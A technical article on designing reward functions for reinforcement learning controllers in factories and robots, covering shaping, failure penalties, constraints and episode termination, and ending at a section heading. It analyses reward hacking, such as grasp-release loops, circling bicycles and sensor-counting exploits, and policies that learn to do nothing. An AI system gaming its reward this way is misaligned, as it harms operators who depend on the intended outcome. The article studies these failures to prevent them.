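# Reward design for reinforcement learning in physical industrial systems

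## How a reward function steers a plant controller

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Engineers now apply the technique to packing lines, robot cells, chemical reactors and cooling plants. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that produces the number. This is awkward in a factory because a single number has to cover both the output the plant sells and the ways the plant can fail, such as dropped products, jams, collapsed stacks, worn actuators and overheated vessels.

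For example, a robot might move items from a belt into boxes. Ten times a second, its controller reads the joint angles, the gripper and a camera's estimate of where the items are. These readings make up the *state*. The controller then picks an *action*, such as where to move the gripper next. The learned rule that turns sensor readings into actions is the *policy*. After each step, the controller receives a number called the *reward*. One run of the task is an *episode*, which here begins with an item on the belt and ends when the item is in the box, the item falls on the floor, or a time limit runs out. Sutton and Barto describe almost the same robot in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They suggest a reward of +1 for each object picked up and placed, and a small negative reward at each step for jerky motion.

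Training tries to make the *return* large, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come. Counted from step t, with R for the reward at each step, the return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the sum stops at the last step of the episode. The symbol γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a jam 500 steps away for about 0.7%. For a robot that decides ten times a second, that jam is only fifty seconds off. Anyone who picks γ has therefore already settled a good deal about how much slow failures matter.

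Removing the discount (γ = 1) can also remove the reward for finishing quickly. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, and it never gets better at escaping, because an escape after ten thousand steps earns as much as an escape after ten. The packing robot would have the same problem. Designers can fix this with a discount or with a *step cost*, a small negative reward at every step. A *failure penalty* is a negative reward for a physical failure, like the −3 in the same chapter for a can-collecting robot that runs its battery flat and has to wait for rescue. Choosing the size of such a penalty is harder than this example suggests.

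### Between the feedback loops and the interlocks

Ordinary feedback loops, rather than a learned policy, usually drive a plant's heaters and motors. Each loop holds a temperature, flow or position at a target value, the *setpoint*. Most are PID controllers, which correct the error using its current value, its sum over time and its rate of change. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) places these loops at the foundation of plant automation, with a layer above that adjusts the setpoints to meet economic objectives. A learned policy fits naturally into that upper layer, though the survey also covers policies that tune PID loops or contain a PID structure.

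In the textbook's bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria, the policy chooses target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers operate the heating elements and motors to reach them. In the packing cell, the policy would send a target position and speed for the gripper, and the joint controllers would calculate the motor currents.

The policy's commands are subordinate to *interlocks*, independent devices or programs that stop or override equipment when it reaches a limit. If somebody opens the door of the robot's cage, an interlock cuts the power, regardless of what the policy has just commanded or how much reward the next grasp would have earned.

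*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's motors, its sensors and the calculation of the reward. A physical quantity affects the policy only through the signals the environment returns to the learner. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) gives the example of a factory machine whose controller reads a temperature. The controller acts to lower a high temperature only because high temperatures have led to penalties before, so it would not learn to prevent overheating that was never penalized.

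### Why most training happens in simulators

Trial and error is expensive on physical equipment. The learner in Randløv's article rode a simulated bicycle, and its only feedback was a penalty each time it fell over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

Industrial tasks can take far more attempts than that. A million grasps at five seconds each would occupy a real robot nonstop for 58 days, and it would drop things in most of the early attempts. In batch chemistry, Bloor and colleagues call the cost of gathering data a significant obstacle. They describe a two-stage method from bioprocessing in which the policy trains at length on an approximate model, then continues training on the plant to adapt to its real behavior. The difference between the model and the plant is the *simulation gap*.

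### Paying for progress

The packing robot's +1 for a boxed item is part of the *true reward* because it measures something the plant's owner cares about. But it is nearly useless early in training. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, which almost never puts an item in a box, so nearly every episode returns zero and gives the learner nothing to improve on.

Designers add a *shaping reward* to guide learning, not to measure a desired outcome. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes the training reward as R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward. The designer judges the finished policy on R alone. Whether a term belongs in R or F depends on the plant. A penalty on jerky motion belongs in R if jerk wears out the gearbox, but in F if the penalty is there only because smooth motions are easier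 to learn from.

Sutton and Barto argue that designers should use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. They give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them while losing the game.

The packing robot shows how easily this happens. Suppose its designer adds 0.1 for every grasp, which seems reasonable, since nothing gets into a box without a grasp. Take γ = 0.99. A competent policy that grasps on the first step and places the item nine steps later has a return of 0.1 + 0.99⁹, or about 1.01. Another policy grasps the item, lets go, grasps it again, and carries on like that for ever, with a grasp every two steps. Its return is

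0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 5.03

which is five times as much for an empty box. A time limit of 200 steps only brings it down to about 4.35.

The loophole depends somewhat on how the episode ends. In the calculation above, the episode ends when the robot boxes the item, so the robot earns no further reward. If it went straight on to the next item and took ten steps per item, it would earn 0.11 per step (ignoring the discount), compared with 0.05 for the loop. Boxing items would earn more than the loop as long as each item took fewer than 22 steps. Even then, a robot early in training might well settle into the loop, because it is much more likely to discover opening and closing the gripper by chance than a complete placement.

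The classic case of this kind is a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Once it could balance, they wanted it to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for getting nearer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reproduces the passage on these experiments.

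Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with a few positions on a road. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gains 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. With no discount and no time limit, repeating those two steps eventually earns more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

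### Shaping that takes back what it gave

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general repair, and traced several well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping rewards that lacked the right form. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the *potential*, and pays the learner for changes in the score. A step from state s to state s' earns the shaping reward

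F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

For the packing robot, let the potential be 0.1 while the gripper holds an item and 0 otherwise. A grasp gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. A release on the next step gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099 because it comes one step later. The two rewards cancel exactly, so the robot no longer gains anything by repeatedly grasping and releasing an item. Releasing the item into the box also brings the −0.1, but the true reward of +1 outweighs this penalty.

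The cancellation does not depend on the details of the example. Write out the discounted shaping rewards of an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) enters with a plus sign in the first bracket and with a minus sign in the next. So does γ²Φ(s₂), one bracket later, and so on down the line. The sum telescopes, and only its two ends survive:

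γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) contributes the same amount to every policy's total reward. The policy can affect where the episode ends, however, so the standard condition is that the potential be zero in every final state. Every policy then collects the same shaping total from a given start, and the policy that was best under the true reward is still best.

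This condition is easy to break in practice, especially with time limits. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that an episode stopped at step H leaves a surplus of γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on the policy and so can change which policy is best. A packing robot that picks up an awkward item and holds it until time runs out would keep that surplus. Setting the final potential to zero, whatever the gripper is holding, makes the last step take back the 0.1. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the surplus arises because each step subtracts the potential added by the step before it, and no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

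Correct shaping can look like a mistake. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) suggests a common potential for a robot arm, the negative distance to the target. Suppose the arm drops its item 0.4 metres short of the box and the episode ends there. The final potential is zero and the one before it was −0.4, so the shaping term adds 0.4 to the reward for the step on which the item fell. This only brings the shaping total up to that of every other episode from the same start, but someone debugging the code could understandably mistake it for a bonus for dropping the item and delete it. If the designer wants to penalise drops, the penalty belongs in the true reward.

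Leaving out the γ is a smaller mistake. With F = Φ(s') − Φ(s) and a discount of 0.99, each grasp and release yields a net gain of 0.001, and repeating the cycle forever yields about 0.05. That matters little compared with a reward of 1 for a boxed item, but it would matter if the potential were a hundred times larger.

The theorem can also be stated for single actions. Shaping lowers the expected return of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds under any policy, so near-best policies also stay near-best. The theorem also suggests using an estimate of the return still obtainable from each state as the potential. In a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of −1, Ng and his co-authors used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

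Such a guess is knowledge about how to do the task, which Sutton and Barto would rather put into the learner's initial value estimates than into the reward. But for simple learners that keep a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the table at Φ, according to a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that Bahrpeyma reports.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may change the best policy. A shaping term without the potential form can still be harmless in a particular plant, but someone has to show this for that plant. Even with potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy, training may take very long to find that policy or never find it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary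 shaping, but were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. The lower sensitivity may matter more than the speed to an engineer who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights.

### Reward hacking and faulty instruments

Circling bicycles and endless grasping are cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and may therefore put things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Potential-based shaping prevents one form of reward hacking, but it does not correct a true reward that is wrong to begin with, such as the robot's.

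A controller can also earn a high return while the box stays empty for reasons outside the reward function. Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking the intended limits of the training environment. The distinction matters in a plant because the two problems need entirely different repairs.

Suppose the simulator gives cardboard too much friction, and the policy learns to pinch each item by one corner. The items do reach the box in simulation, so the reward function scores them correctly. On the real robot they slip, and the return drops sharply. The simulator needs correcting, and rewriting the reward would not help. Training across a range of friction values may help if friction is the only uncertainty, but it will not help if the simulator treats soft bags as rigid bricks. Bloor and colleagues make the same distinction between uncertain values inside a model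 and a model with the wrong structure.

A sound reward rule can also fail because of the sensor used to apply it. For example, a policy might earn +1 for each boxed item, as counted by a light beam across the mouth of the box. An empty gripper that dips through the beam also adds one to the count, so the policy can learn to dip without placing an item. Weighing the box would reveal the false counts.

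A practical check is to run the policy on the real robot, log the reward, and have a person count the boxed items. If the logged reward is well below its level in simulation, the first thing to check is the simulator. If the reward stays high while the boxes are empty, either the formula rewards the wrong thing or a sensor is miscounting. Engineers can usually tell which by looking at the events that produced the reward.

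### Limits stated outside the reward

When a reward combines several goals into one number, a policy can make up for doing worse on one goal by doing better on another. If a boxed item earns 1 point and a dropped one loses 2, a policy that boxes three extra items for every extra drop earns a higher total. That trade may be acceptable for biscuits, but a similar one probably isn't for the temperature of a reactor, and engineers often prefer to state temperature limits separately, as a *constraint*.

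The mathematical model behind all of the above is the Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second count, the cost C, with a budget d:

maximise E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] subject to E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T] ≤ d

Here E stands for the average over many episodes. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost per episode stays within d. Some versions also discount the costs. Extra output can no longer make up for an average cost above d, and d is in units that a plant engineer can discuss, such as minutes above a temperature limit per batch.

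Constraining only the average of C allows a severe violation in a single batch. Suppose C is 1 for every minute above the temperature limit and d is 1. A policy that runs one minute hot in every batch meets the constraint, but so does one that keeps 99 batches below the limit and runs the hundredth hot for 100 minutes, which may be long enough to lose the reactor. Bloor and colleagues call constraints in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". Setting d to zero would forbid violations in theory, since C is never negative and can average zero only if it is always zero. But training estimates the average from a finite number of episodes, which cannot distinguish a violation probability of zero from one in a million.

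Bloor and colleagues' own formulation is stricter, requiring the state at each step to stay inside its permitted region with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The engineer chooses δ, and δ = 0 gives a hard limit. This requirement applies to the finished policy but not to its behavior during learning, which the survey treats as a separate field called safe reinforcement learning. Where even one violation is unacceptable, the designer can add an *action mask*, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, and give final control to an interlock that takes no part in the learning.

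## How large the penalty for a failure should be

Suppose the packing robot can either attempt an item or leave it on the belt for a person to pick up. A correct placement earns +1, a drop earns −c, and leaving the item earns 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). At exactly that success rate, the *indifference point*, attempting the item and declining it are worth the same.

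| Drop penalty c | Indifference point | Drops accepted | Expected reward at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 | +0.90 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 | +0.50 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 | −4.00 |

A robot that places 95% of items correctly does best by working under the first two penalties and by standing still under the third.

The rule also runs backwards. If a plant manager would tolerate one drop in 20 attempts but no more, the matching penalty is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Any other number, including a round one like 10 or 100, implies some tolerable failure rate too, whether or not anyone has worked it out. (The box-folding robot described later has a single constant of this kind.)

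Declining an item usually carries a small loss. If the rewards for success, failure and declining are S, F and D, then attempting and declining have equal expected reward when the probability of success is (D − F)/(S − F). Suppose a placement earns 1, a drop earns −9, and having a person pick up a declined item is as bad for the plant as losing half a placement, so D = −0.5. This indifference point is then 85%, down from 90% when D = 0.

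### Pricing a jam

The main harm from a jam is lost output, which is easy to measure in boxed items. If a line handles 30 items a minute and a jam stops it for five minutes, the plant loses 150 items. With c = 150, the indifference point is a success rate of 150/151, or about 99.3%. If every failure jams the line, a gripper that succeeds 99% of the time loses about half an item per attempt on average.

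A penalty of 150 for every failed grasp is far too high for most failures if only some of them jam the line. Suppose one failure in ten causes a jam and the other nine only drop an item, which warrants a penalty of 1. The average penalty should then be 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 1 = 15.9, which puts the indifference point at about 94%.

A failure usually costs more than the lost output. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can add the terms without inventing weights. For cars, this means putting a price on things like a small risk of death, but a plant already has many of the prices it needs. If each item brings in $0.20 and a technician's visit costs $20, the jam costs $30 in lost items plus $20 for the visit. The total equals the revenue from 250 items, which raises the indifference point to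 99.6%.

The reward should count the five-minute stoppage only once. Suppose the simulator stops the belt for five minutes after a jam and the episode continues. A jam already makes the policy miss 150 placements, so adding an explicit penalty of 150 brings the total loss to 300. The indifference point rises to 300/301, about 99.7%, and the robot would decline items that it could place 99.5% of the time, even though attempting them would benefit the plant. Knox and colleagues call such overlaps redundant attributes. Their example is a reward function for a car that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts the same damage twice.

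Deleting the explicit penalty to fix this can make things much worse. At ten decisions a second, an item arrives every 20 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the 150 missed placements add up to only about 4.5 after discounting. That would put the indifference point at about 82%. It is safer to keep the explicit penalty and have the simulator skip the stoppage, so that the next item arrives straight after the jam.

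### Failures that arrive late

The discount shrinks explicit penalties as well. Suppose the robot seats an item badly, and 500 steps later the box jams the sealing machine. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for the jam is discounted to about 0.66 at the moment of placement. The placement earns +1, so even a policy that caused this jam every time would gain more from each placement than it lost.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty has to be to survive such a delay. They assume that once the system has passed the point of no return, the failure follows within H steps. After the failure, the learner pays K at every step for ever. The most a doomed policy can earn is the highest step reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by −K from then on. The least a safe policy can earn is the lowest step reward, r_min, for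 ever. The safe policy wins even in this worst comparison if

K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With step rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty repeated at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 for a failure that follows within 10 steps. For a failure that takes 500 steps, the single penalty has to be about 15,100. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Still, the term γᴴ shows how quickly the required penalty grows with the delay. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots that could fall over or hit their heads, and looking ahead ten steps was enough to reduce the number of failures.

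For a jam fifty seconds away, changing the discount factor or the step length is probably better than setting a penalty of 15,000. If the policy decides once a second instead of ten times, the jam is 50 steps away, and a penalty of 100 is discounted to about 60. Raising γ to 0.999 instead has nearly the same effect.

### A test with three runs

Published reward functions for self-driving cars give some idea of how often designers check this arithmetic. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from their authors. Nine of the ten gave enough detail for a simple test, in which they estimated the undiscounted return of three drives:

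- a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination;
- a "drive" in which the car stays parked;
- a drive that reaches the destination.

Almost anyone would rank the crash last and the successful drive first. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash above staying parked.

The usual reason is that the car collects reward for distance or speed all the way to the crash. In the reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA, each metre of progress earns 1 point, and total collision damage costs 0.00002. By the reviewers' estimate, half a kilometre followed by a wreck scores 501, and staying parked scores 0. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, which nobody should hold to road safety standards.)

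The other two functions ranked the drives correctly, so the next thing to check was how much risk they accepted. The formula is the same as for the packing robot, with the crash as the failure and the parked car as declining. One function, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit −1. The indifference point is

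(−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 83.5%

The +1 and the −10 alone would give a break-even success rate of 91%. The step penalty lowers this to 83.5% because it penalises waiting. On a route of about 20 metres, a success rate of 83.5% means one collision every 0.11 km.

The other function, for driving through crowds, has an indifference point of 96.2%, or one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper gives a crash return of −515.71 for this function, which must be an error. The function's formula gives about −2,342, and that value does lead to 96.2%.) This function was the strictest of the nine, but a car could still be acceptable under it with a crash rate about 2,000 times the reviewers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

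The test also works for plants, but the outcomes to compare need to be chosen carefully. Half a car journey that ends in a crash is worse than no journey, but half a shift that ends in a jam may well be better than no shift, because the boxes packed before the jam are still good. Comparing three outcomes for one awkward item is easier: the robot boxes it, leaves it, or jams the line with it. The engineer calculates the return of each, including every shaping term and step cost, and solves for the indifference point. Then someone who runs the line says how many jams per thousand such items would be too many. Staff can find this number hard to give, as the cooling plant examples will show, but even a rough answer would expose an error as large as those in the driving papers.

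A weaker test, which needs no probabilities, compares the reward function's ranking of behaviours with a stakeholder's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops this test into a metric of how closely the two rankings match, but warns that the metric is unreliable if the stakeholder's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

### Other checks, and tuning by trial and error

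Ranking and indifference points are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Five of the others are quick to describe:

- Look for shaping rewards that lack a safety guarantee such as the potential form. Thirteen of the 19 driving publications clearly used shaping. None of the eight that the reviewers examined closely separated it from the true reward.
- Look for loopholes. If the trained policy keeps doing something undesirable, calculate the return of one such run, then of the same run with the bad behaviour edited out. If the edited run scores lower, the reward function probably has a loophole.
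- Look for missing outcomes. A packing reward with no term for crushed items is indifferent to crushing them.
- Look for outcomes that count twice, like the five-minute stoppage.
- Write down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten closely examined papers had done so thoroughly.

The last check concerns how designers choose their weights. Eight sets of authors described their process to the reviewers, and all eight were much the same. Each team wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at what it did, and adjusted the weights or terms until they liked the result.

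Adjusting the weights until training works seems hard to avoid entirely, but it has two drawbacks. The final weights suit one learning algorithm and one length of training, so a designer who then trains for longer, or on a different line, is using them in untested conditions. The adjustment also confuses how much a failure costs with which penalty lets the robot learn. Suppose the packing robot refuses to move, and its designer cuts the jam penalty from 150 to 20. The robot starts working, but the plant has in effect agreed to one jam in 21 attempts, even though a jam costs as much as it did before.

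Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. Designers may adjust a separate shaping reward as much as they like, because it is part of the learning method and doesn't change the definition of the task. They may also change the true reward when they learn from a policy's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted. For example, a designer who sees the robot crush soft fruit may add a penalty for crushing that the original reward left out.

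Language models can now do the tuning. In the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes reward functions as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, eight reward functions written by the same model led to success rates from 0% to 89%. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the functions were weighted sums and the revisions mainly changed the weights.

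High scores did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. On simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, though at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, but that force is reason enough to reject the policy. Contact force is hard to see on video, so a person or model that judges a robot by watching it can easily miss this kind of failure, as they could with a gripper that bruises fruit.

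### When the policy stops trying

One objection to penalties as large as 150 is that the robot fails constantly early in training, so it may learn to do nothing and never improve. Knox and colleagues partly agree. However, stopping may be the right policy under a large penalty while the robot is not yet good enough at the task.

If a robot succeeds 60% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 9 for a drop, each attempt is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, so declining is the better choice. But a robot that declines everything gets no practice, so its success rate stays at 60%.

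The penalty represents what a failure costs the plant, which does not depend on how skilled the robot is. The designer can instead help the learner by starting from a policy that is already fairly good, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. In the second approach, the difference between the current penalty and the true one is treated as a temporary shaping reward. With a penalty of 1, the robot that succeeds 60% of the time gains an average of 0.2 per attempt, so it keeps practising. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the learner is working on the original problem. The reviewers suggest this strategy but did not test it, so how fast to raise the penalty has to be found by experiment.

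In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) deliberately produced inaction in a simulated robot arm. The arm has to press a button on a box and can use any part of itself to do so. The reward includes 2.5 times the distance the button has moved, minus up to 0.2 for hitting any other part of the box. They then raised the collision penalty significantly and trained sets of policies with an existing method called Domino. The policies did not touch anything, and their returns ended up near zero.

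The paper's own method first searches for whole arm movements that work, then trains policies with those movements as examples. Its returns also fell under the same inflated penalty, but they stayed much higher than Domino's, and every policy pressed the button. Pressing the button was therefore still the better choice under that penalty, and Domino had failed to find a policy that did so. For the 60% robot, by contrast, declining was right given its current skill.

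An engineer whose robot stays still can use the same comparison. The engineer can script one competent run, or guide the arm through it by hand, and calculate its return with the current reward function. If that return is higher than the return for doing nothing, the weights make the task worthwhile, and the learner needs better examples or more exploration. If doing nothing has the higher return, the weights are wrong, or the task isn't worth doing at that failure rate.

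A policy can learn not to act even when the penalty isn't inflated. Braun and colleagues also tried a method that explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters. The noise made the arm hit the box so often that the final policies tended to leave the button alone, even with the normal reward weights.

Some designers reward the robot for moving. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a wheeled robot 500 for getting out of a dead end and subtracts 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. To discourage freezing, it also adds the robot's speed and turning rate to the reward at every step. This shaping reward is not potential-based, so the robot can collect it by shuttling back and forth as well as by escaping. If the bonus averaged 1 per step, 500 steps of shuttling would earn as much as reaching the goal. A time limit well below 500 steps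 would prevent this.

Large penalties also make the learner's estimates noisy. Suppose a gripper succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the reward is +1 for a success and −150 for a failure. The average reward per attempt is 0.995 − 0.75, or about +0.25, so the robot should work. But the reward for a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 10.7, so the average over 1,000 attempts has a standard error of 0.34, which is larger than the average itself. The learner would need about 10,000 attempts to be fairly sure that working is better than standing still. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained learning, names this noise and overly conservative behaviour as the two main drawbacks of large penalty coefficients.

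Making a penalty larger than necessary "to be safe" has a drawback, and beyond a certain size it gains nothing. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a proof that a large enough finite penalty gives the same best policy as a strict constraint. The match is no longer exact for the many algorithms that also reward randomness in the policy's actions. For those, a larger penalty brings the policy closer to the constrained one, but a small chance of failure remains.

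### Ending the episode changes the sums

The penalty for a failure also has to outweigh any penalties the robot avoids by failing. Suppose the robot is holding an item 400 steps from the box. Each step gives a reward of −1, a placement gives +1, a drop gives −100, and both a placement and a drop end the episode. Without discounting, finishing the job scores −400 + 1 = −399, while dropping the item immediately scores about −100, so the best policy is to drop it.

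Discounting happens to help here. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty for the 400 remaining steps is only about 98, so continuing is slightly better than the drop. The same weights therefore lead to opposite behaviour depending on the discount factor, which most of the driving papers did not report.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a task with four states. The goal is two steps from the start, an unsafe ending is one step away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for the unsafe ending is no larger than for an ordinary step, the best policy goes straight there. Once that penalty exceeds 2, the best policy heads for the goal. If the last move before the goal sometimes fails and leaves the robot where it was, reaching the goal takes longer on average, and the penalty for the unsafe ending has to be larger.

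They also derive a general threshold for tasks without a discount that must end eventually:

(highest step reward − lowest step reward) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the longest average time that any policy takes to end the episode. The controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely, and it equals 1 if nothing is random. The numerator is the most that a policy could gain by failing early. Much as in the break-even rule, the penalty has to outweigh this gain, even when a change of policy alters the chance of failure only slightly. If step rewards lie between −1 and +1 and episodes last at most 400 steps, the threshold is 800 when the controllability is 1 and 1,600 when it is one half.

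A penalty above this threshold makes the best policy as safe as the task permits, whatever the other rewards are. Plant operators may not want that for dropped biscuits, where the break-even rule gives a more sensible penalty. In a small grid world with a lava pit, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties made learning slower. Their practical method sets the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far, so no one has to choose a number in advance. The penalty grows as that gap widens.

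When each step earns a positive reward instead of a negative one, ending the episode early penalizes the learner instead of benefiting it. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive at speed, explains the mechanism for Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The estimate for a step is its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. If a collision ends the episode, the learner counts that future value as exactly zero. This lowers the estimate if the future rewards would have been positive, and raises it if the learner would otherwise have faced 400 more steps at −1.

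*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that ending an episode at a failure can strongly deter a policy even without a penalty. In its experiments, a human expert presses an emergency stop when the robot goes wrong, and the robot learns to need fewer stops while staying close to its starting policy. When a stop counted as the end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward for a stop was zero. The remedy is to treat the stop as a *truncation*, where the run ends but the learner still adds the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

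In a packing cell, an item on the floor can reasonably end the episode for good. A time limit, or an operator stopping the cell to clean it, should count as a truncation, because the robot's prospects have not changed. A jam is harder to classify. If it terminates a ten-minute episode after one minute, the robot loses the reward for 270 placements, but after nine minutes it loses the reward for only 30. Neither matches the 150 placements that a jam actually loses, and the explicit penalty of 150 is added to both. Treating the jam as a truncation removes this implicit loss and leaves only the explicit penalty, provided that the learner estimates the value of the line as it will be after the jam is cleared.

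### Penalties that shrink during a violation

Designers can also enforce constraints by ending episodes. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used a method called Constraints as Terminations to train a four-legged robot with an arm to reach given positions on simulated lunar ground. At every step, the program measures how far the robot exceeds each of its limits, such as those on joint torque or body speed, and converts the worst violation into a number δ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ. If the robot violates a hard limit, for example by falling, δ goes straight to 1 and the robot receives no further reward. For soft limits, δ never exceeds 0.25.

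The method works as intended while rewards are positive. The trouble starts when the reward also contains penalties, as it usually does. If the task reward is r and the penalty for using power is q, the robot receives

(1 − δ)(r − q) = (1 − δ)r − (1 − δ)q

so a violation reduces the penalty along with the reward. Suppose r = 1 and q = 3. Within its limits the robot scores −2 for the step. With a soft violation of δ = 0.25 it scores −1.5, and with a hard violation it scores 0. Breaking the limit has become the better choice, for much the same reason as dropping the item 400 steps from the box.

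If r is larger than q, the violation still lowers the score for the step, but the robot has less incentive to save power when it is beyond a limit than when it is within it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this happens where it does the most harm, because violent motions that use a lot of power also tend to exceed the torque and speed limits.

To fix this, they make every term in the reward zero or positive. Instead of a penalty for using power, the robot gets a bonus of e^(−q/μ), where q is now the power used and μ sets the scale. The bonus is 1 at zero power and falls towards 0 as power rises. Multiplying by 1 − δ can then only reduce the reward. They treat smooth motion and stability in the same way, and argue that anyone who enforces constraints through termination should use only zero or positive terms.

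In 5,000 simulated episodes, the trained robot never broke a hard limit. It exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without the soft limits. But it exceeded the speed limit 11.58% of the time. That limit was 0.25 metres per second and an episode lasted ten seconds, so the robot could reach the farthest targets, 2.5 metres away, only by moving at the limit throughout. To keep the policy from becoming overly cautious early on, the designers gradually raised the maximum δ for soft limits from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for penalties.

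These comparisons show that the limits work, but none of them includes a version with the penalties restored. The argument for all-positive rewards therefore depends on the algebra, which is sound but does not show how much the change matters in practice.

The remedy suits a robot that has to hold a position for a fixed time, but it could cause trouble in a packing cell where the episode ends when the item is placed. Suppose the robot earns 0.01 per step for moving smoothly. With γ = 0.99, holding the item still forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as putting it in the box at once. A designer who wants all-positive rewards there should let the episode continue to the next item, so that the robot keeps earning the smoothness bonus after each placement.

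## A food packaging line that must not lose products or ship empty boxes

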